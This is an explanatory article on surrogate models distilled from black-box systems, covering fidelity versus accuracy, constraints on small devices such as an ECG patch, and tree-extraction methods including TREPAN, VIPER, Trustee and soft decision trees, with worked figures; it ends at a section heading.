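# Fidelity of distilled surrogate models that explain black-box systems, with attention to small devices

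## What a surrogate model is and what it must match

A surrogate model is a small, readable model trained to imitate the outputs of a larger one whose workings nobody can follow. People read the surrogate to learn how the larger model arrives at its results. The method belongs to explainable AI, the part of machine learning research that tries to make predictions understandable. It goes back at least to the mid-1990s, when Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published TREPAN, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a neural network. A surrogate is useful as an explanation only to the extent that it matches the original, and researchers call the degree of match fidelity. On small battery-powered devices, memory and computing time limit both the original model and anything meant to explain it.

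In *On-Device Inference versus Wireless Streaming*, Ibrahim, Alkanat and colleagues (2025) designed a neural network for a wearable patch that records the heart's electrical signal (the electrocardiogram, or ECG) and its sounds. Every second, the network takes the latest three seconds of both signals, as 512 numbers, and labels them normal or abnormal. If a majority of recent labels are abnormal, the patch sends the recording to a clinician, who may want to know what triggered the alarm. The network has about 16,000 parameters, very few for a neural network, but a cardiologist would still learn nothing about the patient from reading them.

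### Teacher, surrogate and distillation

The network on the patch is the black-box model, or teacher, a function that takes an input and returns an output. The surrogate, or student, is a simpler model that reproduces those outputs. An engineer can build the surrogate without looking inside the teacher, by running the teacher on a collection of heart recordings and fitting the simpler model to the teacher's labels instead of to a cardiologist's diagnoses. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) call this procedure oracle coaching in *Interpreting Random Forests*, where they compare twelve ways of making random forests readable. A random forest is a model that pools the predictions of many decision trees.

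Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the task as a minimisation. Among all models g of some readable class, the engineer looks for the one with the smallest value of

L(g, h) + λR(g)

Here h is the teacher, L measures how much the outputs of g differ from those of h, and R measures how complicated g is. The formula does not include the true diagnoses. The number λ sets how much fidelity the engineer will give up for simplicity. If λ is zero, a tree can grow until it copies the teacher on every training case, but it will then be far too big to read. A very large λ shrinks the tree until it gives every patient the same answer.

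Distillation means training a student model on a teacher's outputs, either instead of the true labels or alongside them. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave it that name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted a model that needed less computation rather than a readable one, and they argued for copying more than the teacher's final answer. A classifier normally computes a probability for every class, together called its soft outputs, and reports the class with the largest. A network that recognises a photograph of a BMW gives a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between those two carries information about how the network generalises, which is lost if only the answer "BMW" is kept. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, gives a two-class example in which teacher probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both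 become the label 1. On the heart patch, that is the difference between a borderline alarm and a near-certain one, and a student trained only on labels doesn't receive that information.

A surrogate is readable because of its form. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions (is the spacing between beats irregular? is the main spike of each beat unusually wide?) that ends in an answer. A rule list puts similar conditions in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits the case gives the answer, with a default for cases that fit none. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The terms of that sum can serve as an attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a particular output.

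The questions in a tree also have to mean something to the reader. A cardiologist could follow each step of a tree that splits on the 207th of the patch's 512 signal values, but the explanation would have no clinical use. A practical surrogate would work from quantities that cardiologists already use, such as heart rate or the spacing of beats, which software can compute from the same signal. That choice limits fidelity however the surrogate is trained, since the network may respond to details of the trace that those quantities don't capture.

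Surrogates also differ in the range of inputs they cover. A global surrogate imitates the teacher on all its inputs, so one tree would serve for every patient and every alarm. A local surrogate imitates the teacher only near a single input, such as the recording from three in the morning and slight variations on it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate may smooth away distinct regimes in the teacher's behaviour. For instance, a tree that follows the network well for most patients could treat people with pacemakers like everyone else even though the network does not. A local surrogate avoids this problem, but its explanation holds only near that input, so the next alarm needs a new surrogate.

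### Fidelity and accuracy

For a classifier, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the teacher give the same output. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines it this way, and the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists comparison of the two models' outputs as a common test, with examples back to 1995. For numerical outputs, such as a risk score, exact matches are rare, and a common choice is R²:

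R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between surrogate and teacher) ÷ (variance of the teacher's outputs)

A value of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces the teacher exactly, 0 means that it does no better than always predicting the teacher's average output, and a negative value means that it does worse. Finer measures, for probabilities or for single classes, also compare the surrogate with the teacher. Both numbers hold only for the inputs on which they were computed.

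Accuracy, unlike fidelity, is measured against the true answers. The ten invented recordings in the table show how far the two measures can differ. The teacher gets seven of the ten right and raises three false alarms, which is plausible for a small detector. In *ArrythML*, Nagarajan and Polachan (2026) ran two detectors on a microcontroller. The better one was right about 70% of the time before they removed ambiguous recordings from the test, and only 55% of its alarms were genuine.

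| Recording | True state | Teacher | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abnormal | abnormal | abnormal | abnormal |
| 2 | abnormal | abnormal | abnormal | abnormal |
| 3 | abnormal | abnormal | abnormal | abnormal |
| 4 | abnormal | abnormal | normal | abnormal |
| 5 | normal | abnormal | abnormal | normal |
| 6 | normal | abnormal | abnormal | normal |
| 7 | normal | abnormal | abnormal | normal |
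| 8 | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| 9 | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| 10 | normal | normal | normal | abnormal |
| Fidelity (matches with teacher) | | | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Accuracy (matches with true state) | | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Surrogate A has high fidelity but poor accuracy. It is right no more often than a device that never raises an alarm. It is still more useful than Surrogate B to a clinician who wants to know why the patch went off in recording 6, because it reproduces the false alarm and its rules suggest a possible trigger. Surrogate B is the better detector, but it cannot help explain that false alarm because it correctly raises no alarm in recording 6.

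A surrogate's fidelity limits how far its accuracy can differ from its teacher's. When the two models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies can differ by at most the share of cases on which they disagree. For example, a surrogate with 90% fidelity to a teacher that is 95% accurate must be at least 85% accurate on the same cases. A surrogate with very high fidelity can therefore have poor accuracy only if its teacher does too.

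Fidelity and accuracy are less closely related when outputs are numerical. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate's fidelity was high, with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, however, the network's R² was 0.87 and the surrogate's only 0.67, while another linear model, fitted directly to the true costs, reached 0.78. The small part of the network's behaviour that the surrogate missed therefore mattered a good deal for prediction. On a set of California house prices, the surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 both in the middle of the income range, where the training data lay, and in the richest tenth. It predicted prices worse than the network did in the middle range but better in the richest tenth, a difference that could not be inferred from the fidelity scores.

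### In place of the teacher or beside it

Whether fidelity or accuracy matters depends on how the surrogate is used. When the surrogate replaces the teacher, engineers discard the teacher after training and the patch runs the tree. The path through the tree explains each alarm exactly, because that path produced it. The clinician then needs the tree to be accurate, whether or not it matches the discarded network, so surrogate B is the one to deploy. The drawback is any accuracy lost by using a readable model.

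When the surrogate stands beside the teacher, the network still makes the decisions and the surrogate only explains them. Its fidelity therefore limits how informative it can be. At 90% fidelity, one input in ten gets an explanation for an output that the network did not give. Software can catch these cases by running both models and withholding the explanation when they disagree, but an explanation can still be wrong when they agree. Mairhöfer and colleagues point out that training on the teacher's outputs ensures only that the predictions are similar. In their simulations with linear effects, a linear surrogate closely matched a forest model's predictions but poorly matched the set of variables that the forest used. A clinician reading such a surrogate would be given the wrong reasons for a correct alarm.

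Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, bases a well-known objection on this gap. As Vidal and Ferry relay it, an approximate surrogate adds another layer of opacity and possible error to the model it is supposed to clarify. One reply is to require a surrogate that matches the teacher on every possible input. Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer showed in 2020 that this is possible in principle for random forests and similar tree ensembles, which can be compiled into a single tree of minimal size with identical outputs. Finding that tree is NP-hard, however, so no known method solves every instance in reasonable time, and the tree may still be too large to read. Most surrogates in use are approximate and agree with the teacher only on some finite set of test inputs.

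A middle course is to use a readable model for inputs inside a clearly described region and the black box for the rest. Each decision by the readable model comes with an exact explanation.

### The budget of a small device

A patch like this runs on a microcontroller, a single cheap chip that holds a processor and its memory. According to *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues, 2025), these chips usually have up to several hundred kilobytes of SRAM, often less than a megabyte of Flash, a clock speed of tens to a few hundred megahertz, and a power budget of milliwatts or less.

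SRAM is the working memory, which holds the input and intermediate results during a prediction. Flash is the permanent store for the program and the model's trained weights. A model must fit within both. Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems*, explain that a network's widest layer determines how much working memory it needs, because the chip can reuse the space once a layer is done, while the total number of weights drives the demand for Flash. *What changes after deployment?* (2026) notes that firmware and other overhead also take up a noticeable share of SRAM, which leaves less for the model. According to *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025), a model that exceeds the available SRAM can fail silently.

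Engineers usually save space by storing each weight as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number, and this changes what a surrogate has to match. When Ibrahim and colleagues converted their heart network to 8-bit integers, its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 90.6%. By the arithmetic above, the two versions must disagree on at least about 7% of test cases. A surrogate distilled from the full-precision network would therefore explain a different model from the one running on the patch.

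Processor time is a separate limit, usually measured as latency, the delay between input and output. One speech-recognition network that Zhang and colleagues tested needed 254 of the 256 kilobytes of SRAM on a small board and fitted comfortably in its Flash, but took 3.8 seconds per prediction. A model that slow could not work in a heart monitor that must produce a label every second. A smaller model is not necessarily faster. Of the two heart-rhythm detectors that Nagarajan and Polachan ran on the same chip, the 180-kilobyte one took 9 milliseconds and the 42-kilobyte one took 71. The smaller detector is slower because it is a convolutional network, which stores few weights but applies them many times along the signal.

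Zhang and colleagues found that a given microcontroller draws nearly constant power whatever network it runs. Since energy is power multiplied by time, its energy use is roughly proportional to latency. The energy used per unit of time depends on the hardware. The heart network of Ibrahim and colleagues took 80 milliseconds and 0.61 millijoules per prediction on an ordinary processor, and 21 milliseconds and 0.09 millijoules on a neural accelerator in the same chip. At one prediction a second, the processor would use about 52 joules a day and the accelerator about 7.

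A surrogate that replaces the teacher frees the memory the teacher used, while one that runs beside it needs additional memory on the patch, unless it runs on the clinician's computer and uses the recording that arrives with the alarm. In that case, the patch needs energy to send the recording by radio. Ibrahim and colleagues measured 2.64 millijoules to send 12 kilobytes, about half a minute of ECG, which is as much energy as thirty predictions on the accelerator.

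Explanation latency, the time from a decision to the delivery of its explanation, depends mainly on how often the method runs the teacher. An engineer can train a global tree in advance on a large computer, and reading its answer takes a handful of comparisons. A local surrogate, however, needs new teacher outputs for every alarm. Burger used 3,000 of them to fit each local surrogate in a test problem with only two input features. At 80 milliseconds each, that many outputs would take the patch's processor four minutes.

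## Decision trees extracted by querying the network

A decision tree that learns from recorded data runs short of examples as it grows. With 2,000 heart recordings and even splits, the first split uses all 2,000, but a split four levels down uses only 125. A surrogate can avoid this shortage because an engineer can make up new inputs and run the teacher to label them. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) built the TREPAN algorithm on this idea. Later methods mostly differ from it in how they choose the inputs.

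### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN first runs the network on the network's training examples and replaces the true labels with the network's outputs. The tree starts as a single leaf. To split a leaf, the algorithm collects the conditions on the path to it and generates random inputs that satisfy all of them, which the network then labels. If a network predicts heart disease and the path is "over 60" and "high cholesterol", every generated input is a patient over 60 with high cholesterol. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 instances for every split, counting training examples and generated ones together, so that even the lowest splits were not based on only a few examples.

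TREPAN generates examples for the network to label by modelling each feature separately, with frequency counts for categories and a smoothed curve for continuous quantities, and drawing a value from each model. Because this ignores how features vary together, it can produce patients with combinations of age, blood pressure and symptoms that never occur in practice. Some of the tree's splits may therefore describe how the network labels these unrealistic patients.

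Most tree algorithms finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead always splits the leaf with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. Take a half-grown tree with two leaves left to split. Leaf A receives 40% of inputs and agrees with the network on 95% of them, which gives 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020. Leaf B receives only 10% of inputs but agrees on 70%, which gives 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030. These products are the shares of all inputs on which the tree is currently wrong about the network, so TREPAN splits B first. Suppose one of B's children then receives 6% of inputs at 95% fidelity and the other 4% at 90%. Their scores are 0.003 and 0.004, the fidelity of the whole tree has risen by 2.3 percentage points,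 and leaf A is next. When the size of the tree is limited, this order determines which splits get into it at all.

A split in a TREPAN tree can be an m-of-n test, which a case passes if at least m of n listed conditions hold, for example at least two of "over 60", "high cholesterol" and "chest pain during exercise". A tree limited to one feature per node would need several nodes to express this test. TREPAN first finds the single-feature test that best separates the network's classes, then tries adding conditions one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one.

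A node stays a leaf if enough queries show that nearly all the inputs reaching it get the same label. In the experiments, the threshold was at least 95% of inputs, with 95% confidence. The tree also stopped growing once it had 15 internal nodes, which are the nodes that contain a test. At 1,000 instances per split, 15 splits require about 15,000 runs of the teacher, plus those for the stopping rule. All of these runs take place before the tree is used.

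Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets. Two were for biology tasks, finding promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins) and finding regions that code for proteins. The other two covered heart-disease diagnosis and the votes of members of the US Congress. For comparison, they trained C4.5, a standard tree algorithm, on the true labels.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, TREPAN | Internal nodes, C4.5 |
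|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They had fewer nodes, but each m-of-n node takes longer to read. On three of the four tasks, the TREPAN trees contained somewhat more conditions than the C4.5 trees.

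The promoter result shows that models with similar accuracy can still disagree often. The tree was only three percentage points less accurate than the network, yet it disagreed with the network on one case in seven. Since the task has two classes, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. The network must therefore have been right and the tree wrong in about 8.7% of cases, and the reverse in about 5.7%.

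These results are now mainly of historical interest because the networks had at most one hidden layer, with no more than 40 units, and the largest data set held 20,000 examples. The procedure remains more relevant because it works on any kind of model.

### More realistic queries

An algorithm could also generate inputs from a model of the whole data set and discard those that don't fit the branch. Leo Breiman and Nong Shang's "born-again trees" of 1996 work this way. But deep branches cover few inputs. If a branch covers one input in a thousand, the algorithm must generate about a thousand to get one it can use.

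In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) avoided generating inputs that fail a branch's conditions, without treating every feature as independent. They modeled the training data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, so features that tend to be high together in the data also tend to be high together in the generated inputs. For each branch, their algorithm calculates how much of each cluster satisfies the conditions on the path, picks a cluster in that proportion, and draws values only from the permitted ranges. They also proved that, as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree converges to the one that unlimited sampling would produce.

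Fidelity on most classification tasks was measured with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. Here the teacher's answers count as the truth, and a score of 1 is perfect. The extracted trees beat ordinary trees in every comparison, though usually by 0.03 or less. The largest gain was on a small prostate-cancer data set, from 0.818 to 0.900.

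The trees also changed less from one run to the next. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model with 2,000 samples per node, 52% of corresponding nodes in any two trees contained the same test, against 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples the figures were 67% and 25%. Even with the better method, then, a third of corresponding nodes contained different tests, and a doctor who read two of these trees might reasonably think that they described different models.

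The diabetes model was a random forest. One of the trees extracted from it predicted a low risk of diabetes for patients over 50 with high cholesterol if they had a diagnosis such as a fungal nail infection. A physician told the researchers that these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes, and suggested that they mark patients who had recently seen a doctor and perhaps received advice. The data fitted this explanation, since patients in that group with no previous visits had a higher risk than those with one. The researchers confirmed that the pattern was in the forest itself and not introduced by the extraction. A clinic that used the forest to assign preventive care could have passed over people who needed it. A ranking of features by overall influence would not have uncovered the problem, because the pattern exists only within that group and none of the diagnoses was among the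 forest's 40 most influential features. However, the forest was a poor predictor, with an F1 of 0.24.

### Controllers and compounding errors

Each action of a controller, such as a model that steers a car or balances a pole on a moving cart, changes its next input, whereas the heart patch's labels don't affect the patient's next heartbeat. A tree can copy a controller almost perfectly on recorded runs and still fail when it takes over. One wrong action may lead to a situation that the original controller never got into, where the tree has no training data and is likely to go wrong again.

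Suppose the student errs with probability ε at each step in familiar situations, and gets every step wrong after its first error. A first error at step t of a T-step task then produces T − t + 1 errors in all, and the expected total is roughly εT²/2. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is about 5 errors, compared with 0.1 if each error stayed isolated. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put the upper limit on the extra cost at T²ε and note that in some tasks the cost does grow with the square of the task's length.

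Their remedy, DAgger, lets the student choose the actions during training. The teacher labels every state the student reaches with the action it would have taken there, and the algorithm trains a new student on all the examples collected so far. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the student's mistakes lead to. The extra cost is roughly proportional to uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can't recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

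*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, which adapts DAgger to decision trees and concentrates on the states where a mistake would lose the most reward. Many controllers that learn from rewards also estimate how much reward will follow each possible action. VIPER weights each state by the difference between the teacher's estimates for its own choice and for the worst choice. If the teacher expects 150 more points after the best action and 145 after the worst, the weight is 5. If the worst action would instead drop the pole and end the game, the weight is 150, and that state appears thirty times as often as the first in the data used to grow the tree.

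VIPER produced a 769-node tree that won every point in the video game Pong, using seven numbers that describe the ball and paddle as input. The smallest DAgger tree that won every point had 7,967 nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, a 2023 paper on finding the best possible trees for such tasks, shows that VIPER's trees still do not offer the best trade-off between size and performance.

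Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, tested how much the states the student itself visits matter. They ran VIPER on Pong with tree size limited to 80, once normally and once using only states that the teacher had visited. Both versions had equally high fidelity on the teacher's states, but the second lost the game with an average score of −7.6, while the first reached the maximum of 21.

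Errors don't always compound this badly. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) trained trees by plain imitation to drive an underpowered car that must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Ordinary trees at least seven levels deep matched the network or did slightly better. A badly timed push in this task probably adds only a few steps.

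Training on the student's states also has a drawback if the tree is meant only to explain the teacher, because some of the states that shape the tree may never occur while the teacher is in control. On Pong, Li and colleagues measured the statistical distance between the states that teacher and student reached, with zero meaning identical distributions. It was 0.34 for VIPER and 0.09 for their own method, which uses only the teacher's recordings and weights each action by its long-term cost. An explanatory tree needs to be right only about the states the teacher reaches, whereas a tree that replaces the teacher must also cope with its own mistakes.

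An extracted tree can also have faults that the network lacks. In a simplified version of Pong, VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that played perfectly in simulation. Bastani and colleagues then used a program that checks every possible starting position and found one near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wavers and may miss the ball, a weakness the network did not have. Because the tree was so simple, they could repair it with one extra node and prove that the new version never loses. Such a proof is a good reason to deploy the tree in place of the network, but the original error was not evidence about how the network behaves. Extracted trees are also not always readable. For a simulated running robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes to come close to the network's score.

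### Trustee and the network-security models

The main evidence that a surrogate can reveal a real fault in its teacher comes from computer security. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) present Trustee, a tool that extracts a decision tree from any black-box model. They applied it to published models with excellent reported results, then tested those models to check what they had inferred from the trees.

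Unlike TREPAN, which makes up inputs, Trustee uses a data set that the engineer supplies, normally the teacher's training data. This suits internet traffic, since randomly chosen values would rarely form a valid message. It would suit the heart patch for the same reason, as an engineer who wanted new recordings with a heart rate above 100 would have to invent whole heartbeats.

Trustee first labels the data with the teacher's outputs. It then draws a random sample (Jacobs and colleagues suggest 30% of the data) and splits it into training and test parts. A standard algorithm grows a tree on the training part, and Trustee compares the tree with the teacher on the test part. When the two disagree on a case, Trustee adds another copy of that case to the data with the teacher's label, so later samples are more likely to include it. After about 50 rounds, Trustee keeps the tree with the highest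 fidelity.

That tree may have hundreds of nodes, so Trustee ranks its branches by how many inputs follow each one and keeps only the top k, with ten as a suggested starting point. An older pruning method, which the related tool Metis uses, gave about the same balance of size and fidelity, but choosing k directly sets how many rules readers have to go through. Trustee's pruning handles rare cases worse because it removes their branches first.

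Trustee runs the whole procedure about ten times and returns the pruned tree that agrees most often with the others, which guards against an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues extracted 50 trees from one model without this repetition, most agreed closely, but a few matched the rest on only about 80% of inputs.

Trustee's reported fidelity was 1.00 for one of seven models and 0.99 for the other six, measured by F1 for classifiers and R² for numerical outputs. The model with the score of 1.00 was a neural network that distinguishes encrypted virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic. It reads 784 bytes from each recording. Trustee reproduced all its decisions on the test data with a tree of three tests, each on a single byte, and none of the three bytes had anything to do with encryption. The non-VPN recordings began with an extra block of hardware addresses that about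 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same position in the file held different information in the two classes, and a model could tell them apart by file format alone. The most important byte, for example, was a protocol number in most VPN recordings and part of a hardware address in the others.

Jacobs and colleagues then rewrote those three bytes in the VPN recordings to look like non-VPN traffic. The tree's rules predicted that the network would now misclassify every VPN recording, but its F1 stayed at 0.955. The network could evidently use other features, so the tree had identified bytes the network did not need, despite having perfect fidelity on the test data. The tree had still identified the right part of the file. Altering bytes 32 to 63 lowered the network's F1 to 0.856, and altering the first 128 bytes lowered it to 0.398, about what guessing would achieve. The network was relying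 on irrelevant header data, though not in the way the tree described.

A similar problem appeared in a random forest that detects various attacks, including Heartbleed, which tricks a server into sending back the contents of its memory. The full tree extracted from the forest had 899 nodes. Pruned to three branches, it identified every Heartbleed case by the size of the largest packet in the server's replies. When the researchers removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets identified the attacks almost as well, because the attackers in the data set had never closed their connections between messages. The researchers then produced 1,000 new attacks that did close the connection, and the forest detected none of them. These attacks still had the large reply packets, so the pruned tree's first rule should have caught them. The researchers found the fault because they kept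 investigating after extracting the first tree and knew how the attack works.

The tree was a better guide to Kitsune, a system that gives network traffic an anomaly score. When pruned to three branches, the tree had a fidelity of 0.94 and depended almost entirely on how many packets each device was sending. In the recorded attack, infected devices flooded the network. Jacobs and colleagues spaced out the attack packets without changing their order, and Kitsune's scores fell into the range it gave harmless traffic. Changing the quantity that the tree had identified therefore changed Kitsune's output, which is much stronger support for an explanation than a fidelity score.

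Another model, nPrintML, had an F1 of 0.999 on its original data. The tree extracted from it relied on a counter in each packet that depends on the sender's operating system and distance. All the attacks in the data came from outside the laboratory's network and all the harmless traffic from inside, so the counter revealed which traffic was an attack. On traffic from a university campus, the model's average F1 was 0.282, and it recognised none of 1,344 denial-of-service attempts. This drop confirms that the model generalises badly, but it doesn't prove that the counter was the cause, because the campus traffic differed from the original in many ways.

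Jacobs and colleagues warn that their seven models are not a representative sample, since few published models come with the code and data needed to reproduce them. They also point out that failing to find a shortcut does not make a model trustworthy. An engineer can still use such a tree to find suspicious rules to test on the teacher, if somebody involved knows the subject well enough to recognise them.

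### When the training data are unavailable

Hospitals and banks often cannot share the records that trained a model, and sometimes the records no longer exist. An engineer can still query the model with random inputs, but a tree extracted this way can have very low fidelity on real data. *Explaining neural networks without access to training data* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2024) describes a tree extracted, using invented clients, from a network that predicts whether credit-card clients will miss a payment. The tree's fidelity was 82.7% on the invented clients, the only figure available to someone without the real data, but 25.3% on the real ones. The tree first tested whether an earlier payment had exceeded 373,000, which was true of only 6 of the 30,000 real clients. Almost all the others ended up in a single leaf that predicted default, although about 78% of clients had not defaulted.

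Their alternative, the I-Net, is a second neural network that turns the weights of the first into a decision tree without querying it. It outputs a feature and threshold for each test and a probability for each leaf. To train it, the researchers generate many artificial data sets, drawing each feature from one of five common families of distributions, and train a small network on each. They then adjust the I-Net until its trees match those networks on the artificial data. The trained I-Net can produce a tree for a new network from its weights alone. The engineer must have access to those weights, so the teacher is no longer a black box in the strict sense.

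Across eight real data sets, the I-Net's trees had a mean fidelity of 86.2%, compared with 73.2% for the best of three ways of sampling random inputs. On heart disease, however, the I-Net reached 73.3%, while trees from uniformly random inputs averaged 85.7%. On the credit data it reached 75.8%, one point above the average for uniformly random inputs. Another sampling scheme, whose results varied widely from run to run, averaged 69.2% and produced a tree with 25.3% fidelity.

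Marton and colleagues could make these comparisons because they had the real data. Without that data, an engineer cannot tell whether a particular I-Net tree is faithful to the network. But even a few hundred real inputs, too few to grow a reliable tree, would be enough to detect a failure as large as the one on the credit data.

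## Students trained on the teacher's probabilities

The trees in the previous section learned mainly from the teacher's final answers. When the teacher is a neural network, an engineer can often also get its soft outputs, the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer. These probabilities can show, for example, that one handwritten 2 looks more like a 3 and another more like a 7, even if the probabilities of 3 and 7 are tiny.

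Hinton and colleagues tested how much a student can learn from such small numbers. They removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data, so its only information about that digit was the probability the teacher gave it on images of other digits. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of its mistakes occurred because one parameter, the constant added to its score for the class "3", was much too low. With a higher value, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes, but the researchers chose that value using the test set itself, which inflates the result a little.

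### The distillation loss

A network's last layer computes a raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of class i, and T is the temperature, which is 1 in normal use. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. Take a heart monitor that distinguishes three rhythms and produces these logits for one recording:

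| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 8 | 0.9817 | 0.665 |
| Extra beats | 4 | 0.0180 | 0.245 |
| Normal rhythm | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.090 |

At T = 1, the two less likely classes differ by less than two percentage points, too little to have much influence on training. At T = 4 they differ by more than fifteen. The usual loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

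αT² · KL(teacher ‖ student) + (1 − α) · cross-entropy

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i), where p_i and q_i are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The cross-entropy is −ln of the probability that the student gives to the true class at T = 1. α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the teacher relative to the true labels. Raising the temperature shrinks the teacher's influence on the student's parameters by a factor of about T², which the T² in the formula offsets.

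Suppose a student gives the same recording logits of 8, 0 and 4, and the patient does have atrial fibrillation. The student gives the correct answer the same probability as the teacher does, so the cross-entropy is only 0.018. But it swaps the teacher's probabilities for the other two classes. The teacher's part of the loss, T² · KL, is 0.07 at T = 1 and 2.48 at T = 4, about 35 times as large. With α = 0.5, the total loss is 0.04 at T = 1 and 1.25 at T = 4.

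The best temperature depends on the size of the student. In the digit experiments of Hinton and colleagues, students with at least 300 units in each of two layers did about equally well at any temperature above 8, but students with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4. At very high temperatures the loss weights every logit equally, including those of classes to which the teacher assigns almost no probability, and a very small student lacks the capacity to match them all.

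The choice of α depends on the purpose. Hinton and colleagues wanted accuracy and generally got their best results with a small weight on the true labels. An engineer who wants the student to explain the teacher has a reason to set α to 1, because wherever the teacher is wrong, the true labels train the student to disagree with it.

### Soft decision trees

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) designed a tree that can learn from this kind of loss. An ordinary tree sends each input either left or right, whereas a node in a soft tree assigns a probability to each direction. The node multiplies every input value by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum s into the probability of going right with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). If an input goes right with probability 0.9 at the first node and left with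 probability 0.8 at the next, it reaches the leaf on that path with probability 0.72. Each leaf holds a set of class probabilities that are also learned in training and are the same for every input.

The tree can produce its answer by averaging all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each, or by using only the most probable leaf. Averaging was slightly more accurate, but it makes every node part of every explanation. In a tree eight levels deep, that means 255 nodes instead of the eight on the path to a single leaf. Frosst and Hinton therefore used the most probable leaf.

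On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Frosst and Hinton's eight-level tree was 94.45% accurate when they trained it on the true labels and 96.76% accurate when they trained it on a mixture of the true labels and a network's predictions. The network itself was 99.21% accurate. They do not report how often the distilled tree and the network agreed, but we can calculate bounds from the accuracies. The two must disagree on at least 2.45% of the images, the difference between their accuracies, and on at most 4.03%, the sum of their error rates, because at least one is wrong whenever they disagree. The tree's fidelity is therefore between about 96.0% and 97.6%. On a harder task, recognising capital letters from numerical measurements, the distilled tree was 81.0% accurate and its teacher 95.9%, so the tree's fidelity was at most 85.1%.

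It is less clear that people can read such a tree. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so each node has 784 weights and a path of eight nodes has more than 6,000. The whole tree has about 200,000 weights, which also take up memory. The only practical way to read them is to display each node's weights as a picture. Frosst and Hinton show a node where only 3 and 8 are still likely, and its weights highlight the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. In a tree for the board game Connect Four, the first node separates games with pieces near the edges from games with pieces in the centre. These nodes are easy to understand, but Frosst and Hinton report no test of whether readers can follow a whole path.

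Such pictures are also useful only if each input position means the same thing from one input to the next. In the heart patch's recordings, a beat can fall anywhere in the three-second window, so the same position may hold the peak of a beat in one recording and a flat stretch in another. A picture of a node's weights would therefore mean little to a cardiologist.

In *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018) trained an ordinary regression tree, which tests one feature at a time, to predict the network's logits. Each leaf stores the average logits of the training cases that reach it, and softmax turns them into probabilities. These trees were about 1% to 5% more accurate than trees of the same depth trained on labels. On MNIST, however, each test checks the brightness of a single pixel, so a reader learns almost nothing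 from it.

### One curve for each feature

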